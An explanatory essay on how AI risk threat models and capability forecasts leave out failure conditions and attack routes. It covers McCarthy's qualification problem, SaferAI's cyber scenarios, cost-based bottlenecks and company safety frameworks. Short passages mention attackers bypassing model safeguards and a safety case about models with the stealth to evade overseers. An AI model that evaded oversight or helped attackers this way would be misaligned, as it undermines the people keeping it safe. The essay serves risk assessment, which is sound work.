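# How threat models and capability forecasts for AI systems treat unlikely failure conditions

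## Threat models, forecasts and the conditions they leave out

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what each step requires. A capability forecast predicts when AI systems will be able to do a specified kind of work. People who assess the dangers of AI often use a threat model to identify the abilities an attacker would need, and a forecast to estimate when an AI system might supply them. Harmful plans and predicted advances can both fail for more reasons than anyone can list. People who build threat models and forecasts have to leave most of those reasons out, and the omissions affect their conclusions.

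Threat modelling is an established practice in computer security and, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a common form of scenario building there. For AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes each scenario by its actor, target and vector (the means of attack), then lays out the steps that lead to the harm. For example, a criminal gang that wants money from a hospital has a language model write emails to the staff, tricks one of them into giving up a password, enters the network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. This scenario becomes a small threat model once it includes what each step requires, such as an email good enough to fool a busy nurse. A simple capability forecast would be that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to finish, unaided, a software project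 that takes a skilled programmer a month.

A failure condition is a circumstance that would make such a plan or advance fail. For example, the gang would lose its access if the hospital replaced its servers on the weekend of the attack, which nobody in the gang had reason to expect. An obstacle is a failure condition that the planner expects and has to overcome, such as a login page that asks for a code from the employee's phone. A route is one of several ways to complete a step. If no nurse falls for the email, the gang could buy a working password from another criminal. These terms also apply to forecasts. The cost of gathering training data is an obstacle to the month-long software project. A war that cuts off the supply of chips is a failure condition that many forecasters would not list, and a new training method would be a second route to the same ability.

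Safety engineers use "failure condition" differently, to mean a failure of the thing they protect. Murray and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration rule requiring that failure conditions that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. "Safeguard failure" is a clearer name for such an event because it distinguishes events that help an attacker from conditions that make the attacker's plan fail.

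### The qualification problem

Researchers faced the problem of endless conditions long before anyone wrote threat models for AI. In a 1959 paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would decide what to do by logical deduction from sentences about the world. Sentences about actions immediately caused problems, and McCarthy used a rowboat to show why in *Circumscription* (1980). A traveller can row across a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and compatible with each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes it as the need to presume that an action will succeed once a few essential prerequisites are met.

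McCarthy also gave a comic version, based on an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a listener who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. If the bridge is forbidden, the listener proposes a helicopter. When he is told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording allows all of this, so rewriting it never quite ends the argument.

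His answer was a rule of reasoning he called circumscription. It starts from a statement with an open exception, such as "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it." The reasoner assumes that the only things that can prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If those facts don't imply a leak, missing oars or any other obstacle, the reasoner concludes that the boat can be used. Learning that the boat leaks would cancel this conclusion without contradicting the original statement. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

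An example with toy blocks shows the mechanism more exactly. McCarthy's rule for moving block x onto block y in situation s amounts to this:

∀x ∀y ∀s [ ¬∃z prevents(z, move(x, y), s) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s)) ]

In words, if nothing prevents the move, x is on y afterwards. The program has a short list of things that can prevent a move: one of the two objects is not a block, something is lying on top of one of them, or x is too heavy. Circumscribing "prevents" means treating that list as complete. The program checks the items, finds that none applies, and concludes that the move will work. McCarthy remarks that whether the list is complete depends on how good the program was at finding all the relevant statements. A later draft, *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984), generalised the idea with a single predicate, "abnormal". A bird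 flies unless it is abnormal in the relevant respect, as a penguin is, and the reasoner assumes as little abnormality as the facts allow.

This is a sensible default for someone who has to act, because without one like it nobody would ever get into a boat. McCarthy admits that, read literally, the claim that a tool works unless something stops it is almost empty. It is useful because it prompts the reasoner to form a plan that uses the tool. The traveller can then set off, or first look for facts that might change the plan, and a leak discovered at the bank does little harm.

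The default, however, gives no estimate of how often boats fail. McCarthy's 1984 draft allows a probabilistic reading, but a very coarse one in which a probability is infinitesimal, within an infinitesimal of one, or anywhere in between, with no finer distinctions. The method also does not weigh evidence. McCarthy did not think ordinary probability would solve the original problem either. He argued in 1980 that people form the normal picture of the river before they think of sea monsters, so they have no set of possibilities to which they could assign probabilities. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, argued more generally that a probabilistic theory needs someone to fix the space of possible outcomes in advance, while in everyday life the reasoner does not know which facts are relevant and unanticipated obstacles arise.

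That objection still holds. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to the methods engineers developed for reactors and aircraft. Those methods work when people can specify the possible failures beforehand, but general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and fail in new ways that are hard to enumerate. An analyst who accepts this still has to judge whether an attack is likely enough to worry about, and assuming that nothing abnormal interferes is only a starting point for that judgment.

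Readers can also misinterpret what a threat model leaves out. McCarthy's 1984 draft distinguishes a default that serves as a convention of communication from one that serves as a guess about the world. The first kind applies when a customer orders a bird cage without saying that the bird is a penguin. The builder may fairly assume the bird can fly and put a top on the cage, because the customer had a duty to say otherwise. A reader of a threat model may likewise assume that the analyst considered an unmentioned obstacle and judged it absent, when the analyst may never have thought of it.

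### Conditions that are negligible one at a time

An invented example shows how much the default can hide. A plan has five steps, and each has a 0.8 chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

That estimate assumes that nothing else interferes. If the analyst left out twenty conditions, each with an independent 1% chance of stopping the plan, the chance that none of them occurs is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and the plan's chance of success falls to 0.27. Sixty-nine such conditions would halve the original estimate. A hundred would reduce it to 0.12, because the chance that none of them occurs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

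The combined effect of the hundred conditions depends, to a close approximation, on the sum of their probabilities, even though an analyst who looked at them one by one could reasonably dismiss each of them. For n independent conditions of small probability p, the chance that none occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. A thousand conditions at 0.1% each therefore lower the chance that the attacker's plan succeeds by almost exactly as much as a hundred at 1%. Dividing the causes of failure more finely makes each look smaller without making the plan any more likely to succeed. McCarthy's coarse probabilities cannot represent this combined effect, since a hundred infinitesimals still add up to an infinitesimal.

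Two of the example's assumptions often fail. The first is that the conditions are independent. If all hundred had one common cause, so that they occurred together or not at all, they would reduce the plan's chance of success by a single 1%, to 0.32. Real cases fall between 0.12 and 0.32. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which they consider rarely justified. The second assumption is that the figure of 0.8 leaves out the unlisted conditions. This is true if the analyst considered only the listed requirements when estimating it. If the figure came from a record of real attempts, it already accounts for leaks and sea monsters, to the extent that past attempts resemble the new one, and a further deduction would count them twice.

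In practice, nobody knows how many conditions are unlisted or how likely each one is, because an analyst who could count and measure them would have listed them. The example therefore gives no correction factor for a real threat model, though there are methods of limiting what the omitted conditions could contribute. It does show that being unlikely on its own is not enough reason to leave a condition out.

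### Two directions of error

The omissions so far have all made the plan look too easy, but omissions can also make it look too hard. McCarthy's awkward listener raised both kinds. The leak, the missing oars and the sea monster are failure conditions, and a model that omits them overstates the chance of crossing. Omitting the bridge and the helicopter, which are other routes across, understates the chance because a traveller whose boat sinks may still be able to use them.

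Active cyber defences are a current example of an obstacle that is easy to omit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that leading AI models, given explicit instructions and network access, have carried out multistep attacks on cyber ranges without active defences. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks on which people practise and measure attacks. The paper also reports that the models cannot yet complete a whole attack on their own against well-defended targets. An analyst who applied the success rate from an undefended range to a well-guarded bank would leave out the effect of the bank's defenders. The same rate might be much less misleading for a small firm with nobody watching its network.

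Omitted routes are harder to illustrate, because a route that nobody has thought of does not appear in the threat model. One way to find them is to ask outsiders. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. The argument rests on the theory that an AI system can cause severe harm only if it has situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth (the ability to escape its overseers' notice). The reviewers tested the theory by looking for routes to severe harm that need neither. In one route they analysed, staff come to rely too heavily on AI and the company's safety arrangements gradually weaken, which leaves gaps for a later model to exploit. If such a route is credible, evidence that a model lacks the two abilities is less reassuring.

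A step can also look harder than it is because the testers did not try hard enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) concedes that its scenarios cannot capture all sophisticated misuse, and that its testers may have drawn less out of the models than a motivated attacker would. The danger could therefore be greater than the tests measured.

Jackson and colleagues warn that leaving out the interplay of attackers, targets and defences can lead to both under- and overestimates of risk. Both errors can easily occur in the same model. The account of the hospital attack might omit both the phone code, making the plan look too easy, and the market in stolen passwords, making it look too hard. If these errors cancel out, the final probability may be about right even though the model is wrong about where to put the defences. A reader who knows only that a model is incomplete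 therefore can't tell whether to move the estimate up or down, because alternative routes and repeated attempts raise the chance of eventual success, while unlisted obstacles lower it.

### Who relies on the result

AI developers use threat models to decide which abilities of a system need extra protection. Murray and colleagues describe how the leading companies set capability thresholds, assign safeguards to each, and then test whether a model has reached one. A threshold makes sense only if the ability would remove an obstacle that now stops attackers. If the threat model omits an obstacle that would stop the attacker anyway, the developer may delay a useful product or refuse legitimate requests for little gain in safety. If it omits a route of attack, the developer may release a system that gives attackers real uplift, meaning they can do more with it than without it. The developer may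 also put safeguards in the wrong place, for example by blocking help with deceptive emails, which does little against a gang that can buy its passwords.

The size of a risk estimate can matter to regulators. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to estimate and model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, which Jackson and colleagues note it does not define. They summarize California's SB 53 as requiring developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts the sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the resulting harm. An error in that probability changes the total by the same proportion. If a model of the five-step plan gives an expected $1 billion of damage a year, adding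 the hundred unlisted conditions and changing nothing else reduces the estimate to about $370 million. A regulator who relies on the higher figure may impose costs that the danger does not justify. If the estimate is too low because the model omits a route to harm, the regulator may allow a system that the rules were meant to stop.

Forecasters make the same two mistakes with dates. If they omit an obstacle, the predicted date is too early. Governments and companies then spend money on preparations before they need them, and may pay less attention to the next forecast once the date has passed. If forecasters omit a route, the predicted date is too late, and people who relied on it have less time to prepare than they thought. The mistake can also carry over into threat models that use the forecast. For example, a ministry that doesn't expect AI systems to manage some step of an attack until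 2032 has little reason to check in 2028 whether that step still stops attackers.

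## Choosing which scenarios and conditions to include

Analysts first choose a few attacks to model from the many possible ones, then choose which steps and obstacles to include in each. Several published methods state the rules for these choices, so a reader can work out what they probably excluded.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues, who developed their method at SaferAI, create candidate scenarios by combining one entry from each of three lists, which cover attackers, targets and vectors. For attackers, they use a scale published by RAND that runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). For targets, they use official US and UK lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as healthcare and energy. For vectors, they start from seven types of attack that Google researchers drew from records of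 real incidents. Their cyber example produces 560 candidates, which matches the number of combinations of five attacker levels, sixteen sectors and seven attack types.

They then narrow the candidates by favouring scenarios that have been common in the past, keeping a few novel elements for variety, and removing combinations they consider implausible, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. Among the remaining scenarios, they look for ones where language models would make attacks better, make them more numerous, or make something newly possible. Their example of the last is an attack so fast and broad that it gets past defences that used to be enough, perhaps those of a bank or an electricity grid.

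In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method and ended with nine scenarios. They merged the sectors into four groups of targets and revised the attack types, because some, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack. They also removed near-duplicates, and four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list.

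| Attacker level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Fraud by deceptive email |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion using purchased passwords |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Theft of passwords for sale to other criminals |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic |
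| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware, entering through an exposed application |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware, entering through an exposed application |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage of control systems, entering through the office network |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage of control systems, entering through the office network |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

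None of the nine modelled scenarios covers their fourth group of targets, transport and emergency services. Leaving it out may be reasonable if an attack on a railway is similar enough to one on a power station. But the power station scenario then has to represent both, and anyone estimating total risk has to decide how much to add for the railway. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up breadth for detail and have no figure for total risk.

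Selecting scenarios by past frequency also depends on who keeps the records. Murray and colleagues point out in the cyber report that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation, and they can report only the attacks they notice. Ransomware victims learn of the attack when they receive a demand for money, whereas an unnoticed theft of documents may never enter the statistics. An analyst who relies on these records will tend to leave out attacks that are common but hard to detect.

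The cyber report also requires that the researchers expect AI to make a noticeable difference to a scenario before they include it. This saves effort, but it means that they decide part of the answer before they start estimating. In two of the nine scenarios, the finished models showed no increase in risk from the AI systems available at the time. The researchers could discover this because they had modelled those scenarios. If they wrongly expected AI to make no difference to some other attack, they could not discover the mistake in the same way, because they had left that attack out.

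In all nine scenarios, the researchers assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they use a modified open model. The researchers also leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response, because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions make the attacks look easier. The estimates therefore describe what AI could do for attackers if its safeguards failed and companies added no new defences.

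### When to stop splitting a step

After choosing a scenario, an analyst must divide it into parts that someone can estimate. Murray and colleagues divide the chance that an attack succeeds more finely than the frequency of attacks or the resulting harm, because that part best shows where AI helps and where a defence would work. They keep dividing until an expert could estimate each step and the model includes every way AI might affect it.

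Their remaining rules are for deciding when to stop adding detail. They avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path, steps the attack can do without, and steps whose failure they have already counted. They also leave a step whole if choosing how to split it would introduce more error than asking an expert for one overall estimate. This usually happens when there are data on how often attackers get through a step but not on how they do it.

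Murray and colleagues take the steps of a cyber attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into fourteen aims, or tactics, such as gaining initial access. They exclude a tactic if they see no clear way that failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They divide a tactic into techniques only where this helps, for example where AI is much better at one technique than another. They do not divide a tactic that nearly always succeeds, since the extra detail would barely change the result. For attacks by states, they usually treat initial access as one step because the methods are often unknown and vary widely.

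The reason for this restraint is that finer splitting can lose information. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a list of specific pathways will inevitably miss some possibilities that an expert's overall judgement might have covered. Suppose an expert believes that a state's hackers would get into a certain ministry's network nine times out of ten. The analyst splits this step into deceptive emails, with a 0.5 chance of success, and attacks on exposed servers, with a 0.4 chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

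1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7

The expert's estimate of 0.9 also allowed for a bribed employee, a compromised supplier and other routes that nobody wrote down. The model omits these routes, which makes the attack look harder than the expert thinks it is.

A standard remedy is to add a "leak" term, the probability that the step succeeds by a route outside the model. In this invented case, the leak would have to be about 0.67 to restore the expert's estimate, which is larger than the probability of either listed route. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero to keep their first models simple, and do not claim to have included every path. Their figure for a step with several listed routes is therefore best read as the chance of succeeding by one of those routes.

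Splitting an estimate into steps also causes problems when experts imagine different attacks. One expert may estimate the chance of deceiving an employee while picturing a carefully researched phone call, and another may estimate the chance of avoiding detection while picturing ten thousand identical emails. Each estimate may be sensible, but an analyst who combines them gets the success rate of an attack that nobody would carry out. An overall estimate avoids this because every expert judges the same outcome.

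The rule against optional steps also has a drawback, because an attacker may do something that improves the odds without being necessary, such as studying the victim's working hours before sending an email. The cyber report acknowledges that its models do not represent such steps directly. The probabilities of later steps are meant to reflect the quality of preparation, so its effect depends on whether the experts remember it when they estimate those steps.

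Murray and colleagues also save effort by not estimating AI's effect on any step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time. This omission matters little for one step, because even perfect AI help could multiply its chance of success by at most 1.18. But across five such steps, AI help could multiply the overall chance of success by up to about 2.25.

Expert review is the main protection against a bad choice of steps, but reviewers may find wrong probabilities more easily than missing steps. Murray and colleagues tested a reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch wrong probabilities, although only one person was tested. To test the choice of steps, they would have had to delete one and see whether he noticed. The cyber report also warns that experts who receive a finished model may adjust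 their own estimates towards it. It suggests having several experts build models separately and then agree on one, which would take more work but might also reveal steps that only one of them had included.

### Choosing steps by their cost

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google (2025), who supplied the list of attack types, use a different rule to select steps in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They first chose seven types of attack based on how common and harmful they are and how much AI is likely to help, drawing on more than 12,000 records of people trying to use AI in cyber attacks. They then looked for bottlenecks, the steps that most hold an attacker back, which they defined as any phase that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

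To measure those resources, the researchers selected thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. The experts estimated what a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each attack without AI. For each phase, they gave the days of work and any direct expenses, and the researchers then converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. Two experts reviewed seven of the cases. One expert estimated each of the other six, and a second commented on the result.

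Weaponization, or preparing the malicious tools, took about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, took 19%. Command and control, which keeps the attacker in contact with the compromised machines, took 6%, and installation, which secures a lasting foothold, took only 3%.

This rule fits the concern that AI could make the expensive steps of complex attacks cheap, letting many more people attempt attacks that only well-funded groups have been able to afford. But a step's cost doesn't always reflect its difficulty. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 for malware that works 95% of the time and $500 for an email that fools its reader 10% of the time. The 10% rule keeps the malware and drops the email. Yet making the malware perfect would raise the attack's chance of success by only about a twentieth, while an AI system that doubled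 the email's success rate would double the attack's chance of success.

The results of Rodriguez and colleagues show a similar mismatch. They tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on fifty security challenges. It solved 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection or hiding the attacker's identity, and about 6% of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers connect the model's best skills mainly with the installation and command-and-control phases, which cost the least on average. An analyst who used only the cost rule would usually have left out tasks that test these skills. The researchers included them, and their earlier review of incident data had already listed evasion and persistence among the hurdles for malware.

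Which steps meet the 10% threshold also depends on how the analyst divides the attack. A phase that takes 30% of the budget is a bottleneck, but if the analyst splits it into four equal parts, each takes 7.5% and none qualifies. The list of bottlenecks also changes when costs change. If AI cut the $60,000 malware bill to $6,000, the whole attack would cost $46,000, and a $5,000 step would rise from 5% of the total to nearly 11%. Analysts therefore need to repeat the exercise whenever the cost of a major step falls sharply.

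Finally, the survey describes what it would cost a skilled person to repeat attacks that had caused or threatened exceptional harm. A beginner might find exploitation impossible even where a specialist can do it in a few days. The survey also omits attacks that defenders stopped early, so it misses the steps at which those attackers failed. Murray and colleagues prefer to find bottlenecks from probabilities, which apply to more kinds of risk and are easier to combine, but they regard this approach and the cost-based one as complementary. An analyst who has both measures can keep a step if it is either expensive or unreliable.

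### Starting from the AI system

All of these methods begin with attacks that people already know about. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that this leads assessors to examine the commonly cited dangers and not record why they ignored others. Their method starts instead with categories of features of the AI system: what it can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do (such as running code or sending messages), and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace possible paths from these features to harms, and also work backwards from each kind of harm to the features that could produce it.

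Jackson and colleagues add that the method covers harms from incompetence as well as from competence. A grid of actors, targets and vectors has no place for accidents. For example, an AI system that a hospital allows to write prescriptions could give thousands of patients the wrong dose. No combination of attacker and vector would produce this scenario, because nobody attacked the hospital, but an assessor who asks what could go wrong with the ability to prescribe should find it quickly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none.

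The broader search can also obscure individual conditions. Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they have too little data for precise figures. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto's group calculates the likelihood of misuse from the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. Obstacles that could defeat a plan, such as locked doors and alert employees, are all part of the last estimate. A reader can see that the assessor considered an unusual scenario, but may not be able to tell which obstacles the assessor had in mind.

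Murray and colleagues describe the resulting choice of scenarios as systematic but potentially overwhelming. The search also doesn't find every hazard, because the assessor samples from the possible hazards and works within the chosen categories. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that some risks will be impossible to foresee and recommend leaving an ample margin for them.

### Tests in company frameworks and in law

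AI developers make a similar selection when they write their safety frameworks, the public policies that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three leading companies word their rules on cyber attacks. The wording differs enough that one company's rule could cover an AI system that another's would not.

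Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, assigns a "High" level to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Its examples are a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets and one that automates the discovery and use of practically important vulnerabilities. To apply this test, the company's staff have to know where the bottlenecks are, and if their threat model omits the step that stops attackers, they may overlook a system that removes it. The higher "Critical" level covers a model that can create working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. A system that achieves the same result only by working closely with a skilled person might not meet either description.

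Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, uses expected harm as its test. It covers models that give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This test can include a scenario regardless of the technical abilities involved, but someone has to estimate the harm and decide what counts as severe. Anthropic's version 2.2 listed destructive cyber attacks as a possible concern but did not settle on a threshold. Anthropic dropped the category in its own version 3.0, from February 2026, but still evaluates its models for cyber abilities.

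Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour through "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If attackers can already do something with a competitor's system, a new model that also allows it may add very little risk. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each release raises the expected harm by 10% over the previous level. Each company could call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the expected harm by 61%. An assessor who compares each model with a world without generative AI will count the whole increase.

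These texts cover only dangers that the companies have already named. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Most developers scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They tended to keep to predefined categories, such as cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may search more widely than its framework promises, although outsiders can't hold it to a search it hasn't promised.

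For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of AI progress, because faster progress could worsen many dangers and is not specific to one path to harm. This test needs no list of scenarios, but a regulator who learns that a developer has crossed the threshold would not know from that what kind of harm to prepare for.

Laws have begun to rely on these choices. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that includes fewer scenarios in its framework may therefore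 have fewer commitments it could violate.

The EU Code lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Chin reports that it also describes features to consider when selecting risks, including whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, how large and fast its effects are, whether they cascade, and how hard they would be to reverse. An assessor who gives most weight to speed will tend to overlook harms that build up gradually. Chin's own list of six risks includes a gradual loss of control, along with environmental and geopolitical risks. But he too selects from commonly discussed risks, and he includes three of the six because leading developers already test for them. If researchers choose topics because companies test for them, and companies test for what researchers discuss, a danger that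 neither group covers can remain overlooked for a long time.

SB 53 sets minimum thresholds for harm of 50 people or $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues note that serious injuries count as well as deaths, and that property damage counts only if it arises from a single incident. Two hundred separate ransomware attacks that each cost a hospital $10 million would cause $2 billion of damage in total, but none would reach the threshold alone. Several of SaferAI's nine scenarios, such as email fraud by amateurs, cause most of their harm through many separate incidents. A developer who modelled only what SB 53 covers could omit these scenarios, even if AI greatly increased the number of incidents.

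### Attacks with no history

The most serious objection to selecting scenarios by past frequency is that it removes the attacks that AI may make possible. Amateurs have rarely sabotaged power stations because they lack the skill, which an AI system might provide. Murray and colleagues remove such combinations of attacker and target before they look for scenarios in which AI matters. An analyst who works in this order may discard an attack because of an obstacle that the next AI system will remove.

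The cyber report accounts for part of this problem. It pairs small and large targets to test whether AI lets the same attackers move up to better-defended victims. The results gave no clear indication of this for ransomware, but showed some increase in the number of attackers choosing large infrastructure sites. These results rest mostly on estimates from language models playing the part of experts. They also concern attackers who are already capable of serious attacks, and provide little evidence about the amateur at the power station.

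The calculation fails for scenarios without precedent, because it measures how much AI multiplies the number of attackers and attempts from a baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If the baseline number of attempts is zero, multiplying it still gives zero, so the analyst has to justify an absolute figure without any past attempts to base it on. The researchers state that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach.

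Even the full list of 560 combinations leaves some of these attacks out. Its attackers range from hobbyists to states, and its attack types come from past incidents. Experts told Murray and colleagues that an AI agent might attack self-driving vehicles with an AI-driven worm. That scenario is not among the 560 combinations because the original lists contain no AI attacker.

Murray and colleagues concede that their selection is biased towards historically common scenarios. They defend this choice for the next twelve months because they think new scenarios will probably make up a fairly small part of the risk in that time. They wrote in December 2025, so that period is nearly over, and their defence doesn't support a model that looks several years ahead. It also depends on how one measures "small". A new attack with a 1% chance of happening in a year and a cost of $100 billion has the same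 expected harm, $1 billion, as a thousand ordinary attacks that cost $1 million each. The cyber report notes that rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected damage and that its method captures them poorly.

The reply to the objection is that nobody can assess an unpruned list, which is largely true for detailed models. Murray and colleagues report that one model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of knowledge. At that rate, one group of experts would need almost 47 years to model all 560 combinations. Many combinations would also be absurd or nearly identical, so most of the work would be wasted.

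But the effort required is now a weaker reason to limit the number of scenarios, partly because the same researchers used language models to simulate the experts in eight of their nine scenarios. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one. Analysts could include many more scenarios if simulated experts prove reliable, but that remains uncertain. The researchers call for further validation, and in the one scenario where they could compare the two, the predicted total risk was lower with simulated experts than with human ones.

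Analysts can also keep a scenario under review without modelling it in full. For each combination they drop, they could record the reason and what would make that reason invalid. The entry for amateurs attacking power stations might read "attackers lack the skill to operate industrial control systems", with a note to reconsider once an AI system can guide a beginner through that work on a test installation. Writing a sentence or two for each of the 560 combinations would take far less time than modelling them all. A broad search like the one Wisakanto and colleagues propose could add scenarios that the original lists can't produce. Analysts would still have to choose which scenarios to model in detail, but readers could check whether the reasons for dropping the others still hold.

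## Estimating the chance that a multi-step plan succeeds

After choosing the steps of a plan, an analyst has to turn them into one probability. The basic tool is the chain rule. For a plan with steps A, B and C, it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Anterola and colleagues point out that the rule is exact when the analyst defines the factors this way, even if the steps influence each other. Estimating the conditional factors is hard because an analyst can easily use a step's overall success rate instead.

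### Conditioning on earlier success

Suppose that half the gangs attacking hospitals are skilled and get through each of five steps 95% of the time, while the other half manage only 65%. The average at the first step is 80%. An analyst who uses 0.8 for all five steps gets 0.33, but the real success rate is the average of the two groups' results:

(0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.44

The difference arises because unskilled gangs tend to drop out early. About 82% of the gangs that reach the fifth step are skilled, so the chance of passing that step is 0.90.

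Earlier success can also make a later step harder. A gang that got in by emailing the entire staff has probably alerted the security team, so it is less likely than a typical intruder to move through the network unnoticed. There is therefore no standard correction for estimates that take too little account of earlier successes. The analyst has to ask what each success would reveal about the attacker and the target, and what it would change.

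In their model of biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues allow for correlation between stages by estimating the chance of success at each stage for a particular type of attacker, so a team's skill affects every estimate. Their cyber model doesn't separate attackers by type, and they acknowledge that it neglects this correlation.

The cyber model also shows how much a product can change when the estimates change a little. One column describes criminals who take over a company's network. After reconnaissance, which the model treats as certain, the criminals must gain entry, run their own code, obtain administrator rights, move between machines, gather data, send it out and profit from the attack:

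0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

Anterola and colleagues borrowed these values from SaferAI's ransomware scenario for small companies. They then varied the values for the two main bottlenecks in a network takeover, because the ransomware values may not fit those steps. The chance of moving between machines ranged from 0.50 to 0.80, and the chance of sending data out ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Neither range looks extreme, but across them the product more than doubled, from about 0.05 to about 0.12.

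Anterola and colleagues use a much higher chance of success, 0.60, for their harm totals. They base it on trials in which Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, completed an entire attack on a simulated company network six times out of ten. They describe 0.084 and 0.60 as two estimates of the same quantity and do not resolve the sevenfold difference.

Part of the gap may come from comparing different attackers. The values for running code, obtaining administrator rights and gathering data match Murray and colleagues' estimates for ransomware gangs working without AI. The simulation also fixes the attacker's method of entry in advance, although treating entry as certain would only raise the product to 0.14. A reader should check that both numbers measure the same probability before deciding which is wrong.

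### Steps with several routes

If a step has several independent routes, it fails only when all of them fail. Its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For the ministry in the earlier example, deceptive emails with a 0.5 chance of working and attacks on exposed servers with a 0.4 chance gave a 0.7 chance that at least one would work, assuming the two are independent. If the server attack works only against ministries where the emails would have worked too, the chance stays at 0.5. If the two routes work against entirely different ministries, the chance is 0.9. The two probabilities alone don't determine where the chance falls between 0.5 and 0.9.

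The formula also assumes that the attacker can try every route. Murray and colleagues use a separate rule for cases where choosing one route rules out the others. Their example is a thief who can send stolen data through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but can't risk exposure by doing both. If those routes had a 50% and a 40% chance of success, the thief would succeed 50% of the time by picking the better one, or 45% of the time by picking at random.

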